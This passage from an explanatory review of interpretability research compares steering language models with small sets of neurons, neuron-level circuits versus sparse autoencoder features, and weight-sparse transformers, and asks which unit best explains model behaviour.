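Suppose a neuron's activity averages 1.0 with examples and 0.2 without them, and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the right answer's score. Then a′ is 0.8 and the expected effect is 0.4. If the strength chosen in step 4 is 2, the method adds 1.6 to the neuron's activity on every prompt.

The table gives percentage accuracy on prompts without examples, first for the abstractive tasks and then for the extractive tasks. The older function vector technique averages the outputs of certain attention heads and adds the result to the model as a single dense vector.

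| Model | No steering | Function vectors, best layer | 64 neurons, steps 1–3 only | 64 neurons, all steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2 / 28 | 57 / 63 | 66 / 73 | 89 / 98 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 4 / 3 | 33 / 43 | 53 / 65 | 87 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 1 / 12 | not applicable | 72 / 74 | 86 / 96 |

Sixty-four neurons is less than 0.1% of the available neurons, and 4 to 32 were often enough. The full method often matched the ten worked examples.

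The gain from step 4 comes from interactions between neurons. Ernst and colleagues had Llama translate English words into French while they pushed neurons from among the 16 with the largest expected effect. Pushing some of them *lowered* the score of the right answer. When they pushed two neurons in different layers at once, the best strength for one depended on the strength of the other. Ranking neurons by their separate effects is therefore a poor way to predict their combined effect.

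Sets of fewer than 64 neurons worked clearly better when spread over several layers than when confined to one. With 64 or more neurons, a single layer also worked. Spreading the intervention over several layers therefore takes fewer neurons, but the tasks don't strictly require it.

Ernst and colleagues also steered two Gemma 2 models toward concepts in free text, using 500 concepts for each model. In the larger model, with 256 neurons per concept, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets for 150 successfully steered concepts, however different the concepts were. These 81 can hardly represent any one concept, and probably help produce text in general. The remaining neurons were more specific. When the researchers grouped the concepts by the overlap between their sets, most of the groups had related meanings, such as science or informal speech.

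### Why steering does not locate knowledge

The capital-city task shows the difference between steering a model and storing its knowledge. The method fitted its pushes on half of the countries, tested them on the other half, and applied the same push to every prompt. A fixed push can't contain the capitals of countries that weren't used to fit it. It must switch on the model's existing ability to name capitals, and the capitals themselves come from somewhere else.

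The neurons in this study are also unusual. An ordinary neuron passes its total through a fixed function of its own, which makes it a natural unit. Ernst and colleagues steered the individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, which don't pass through such a function. One could rotate the numbers within a head into mixtures of each other, as in the AlexNet rotation test, and adjust the weights on either side to keep every answer the same. Training may still give the individual numbers distinct roles. Repeating the search after a random rotation within each head would test that. Until then, the result is stronger evidence about how few adjustments a model needs than about whether neurons are the right units.

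### Circuits made of neurons

To learn how a model reaches an answer, researchers trace circuits, sets of units and connections that together produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they froze every unit outside it at its average activity. If m is the model's preference for the right verb, M the whole model, C the model with only the circuit working and ∅ the model with everything frozen, then

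faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

They also froze the circuit and left the rest working to get a corresponding score called completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness but 0 on completeness. If the preference for "are" is 4 in the whole model, 0 in the fully frozen model and 3.6 in the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9.

Earlier work had found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Arora and colleagues attribute this mainly to where the neurons were measured. A feed-forward block multiplies its neurons' activities by their outgoing weights and adds up the results. Earlier comparisons had used those sums, which mix the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each unit's influence removed the remaining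 difference, and a circuit of about 200 neurons then scored nearly perfectly on both measures.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model tuned for chat answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 whose descriptions, written by another program, were especially meaningful, and sorted those 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, steering one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

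This is better evidence about a neuron's role than the steering experiments above, because the researchers could compare the effect with a description written beforehand. But the 23 neurons are under a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to understand. Even their descriptions fit loosely, and the groups have clearer roles than some of their members. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words that end in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to cluster and describe them.

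### The case for learned features

Supporters of sparse autoencoders start from superposition. Where a neuron takes part in several concepts, no amount of care in reading it alone will separate them. An autoencoder can have as many entries as its designer likes. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a set of published autoencoders with 425,984 entries, compared with 239,616 feed-forward neurons. (The designer chooses the number of entries, so it isn't a count of the model's concepts.)

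Another argument for autoencoders is that some parts of a network have no neurons to read. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information to later layers. As in attention heads, no fixed function acts on the separate numbers there, so they are unlikely to be natural units. Reading the stream requires finding meaningful directions in it, and autoencoders offer a systematic way to look for them.

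The replies mostly concern what the extra network adds. Arora and colleagues list several problems:

- An autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity imperfectly, so a circuit made of its features includes an error term that nobody can interpret.
- One concept can split into several narrower entries, or an entry can fail on cases that a more specific entry has absorbed. For instance, an entry for words that begin with "A" might stay silent on "Austin" because another entry already covers Austin.
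- Tracking a model through its training takes a lot of extra computation.
- Simpler methods that use labelled examples often do better.

Using features doesn't automatically make circuits small either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 entries had some estimated influence on a single example before any selection.

These results don't show that neurons are easier to understand than features. Arora and colleagues compared the size of circuits, and a circuit of 200 neurons would count as equally sparse whether the neurons' roles were clear or muddled. Their result removes one major reason for preferring learned features, at least inside feed-forward blocks, but it helps little with the residual stream.

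### Models trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep neurons from mixing concepts by training models whose neurons have very few connections. A neuron with few inputs and outputs has fewer ways to combine unrelated concepts. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each training step ends by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. This resembles magnitude pruning, but without resetting the remaining weights to their initial values.

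They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they fitted a mask over neurons and other small parts to find the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

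The circuit that closes strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects opening quotes, responding positively to both single and double ones. Another distinguishes the two types, responding positively to double quotes and negatively to single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The task therefore requires two neurons, but the role of each is easy to describe.

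A second circuit closes nested lists. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. If this interpretation is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because more text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the interpretation correctly predicted what would happen on untried inputs, it has stronger support than a plausible description alone would give it.

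These circuits are favourable cases, since the researchers picked ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Some but not all of the neurons kept a single meaning across all the training data. Sparser models were less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

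*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Frankle and Bau, by contrast, found that pruning produced no extra concept-detecting neurons. The two results are compatible. Frankle and Bau's networks could lose five-sixths of their weights before accuracy suffered, while the transformers here keep only 0.1% of theirs, were sparse for much of their training and lose some ability because of it. Having few weights can make a network's neurons readable, but being able to remove weights without losing accuracy isn't enough to do so.

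### Three views of the right unit

The disagreement comes down to three candidates for the unit that researchers should study, and they lead to different expectations.

| Unit | What one should find |
| --- | --- |
| Single neurons | Removing a neuron harms what its description mentions and little else; circuits of neurons are as small as any others |
| Small interacting sets | A few dozen neurons control a behaviour; their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects; related tasks share neurons |
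| Directions over many neurons | Learned features give smaller or clearer circuits than neurons; removing a neuron also harms unrelated things |

The bed and waterfall neurons, the plural neuron, the "say a capital" neuron and the size of the circuits for verb agreement all support the case for single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further examples, including families of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2 and neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is. A neuron that regulates confidence can have a clear role without representing any concept, so a search for concepts would miss it.

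Small sets of neurons best explain how neurons produce behaviour. Places depend on five or ten neurons more than on one, steering strengths interact, and the groups in the Texas circuit are easier to interpret than some of their members. Studying sets is largely compatible with reading single neurons, since one can describe each member of a set and then study how they combine, as worked for the string-closing circuit.

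The best evidence for directions comes from the side effects of removing neurons. When Bayazit and colleagues suppressed chosen facts in GPT-2, removing whole neurons damaged other facts more than removing individual weights did, as one would expect if facts share neurons. The steering results are not clear evidence against directions, even though 64 separate neurons beat the dense function vectors by a wide margin. Ernst and colleagues' method fitted its neurons, and the strength of each push, to each task separately, while the attention heads behind the function vectors were chosen for their effect across several tasks. In the free-text experiment, which used recent dense methods for comparison, the two approaches performed about equally well.

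Removing random groups of neurons barely affected any category of place, and editing them never installed a new fact. This is consistent with all three views, since each requires particular neurons or combinations of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge sits in arbitrary groups.
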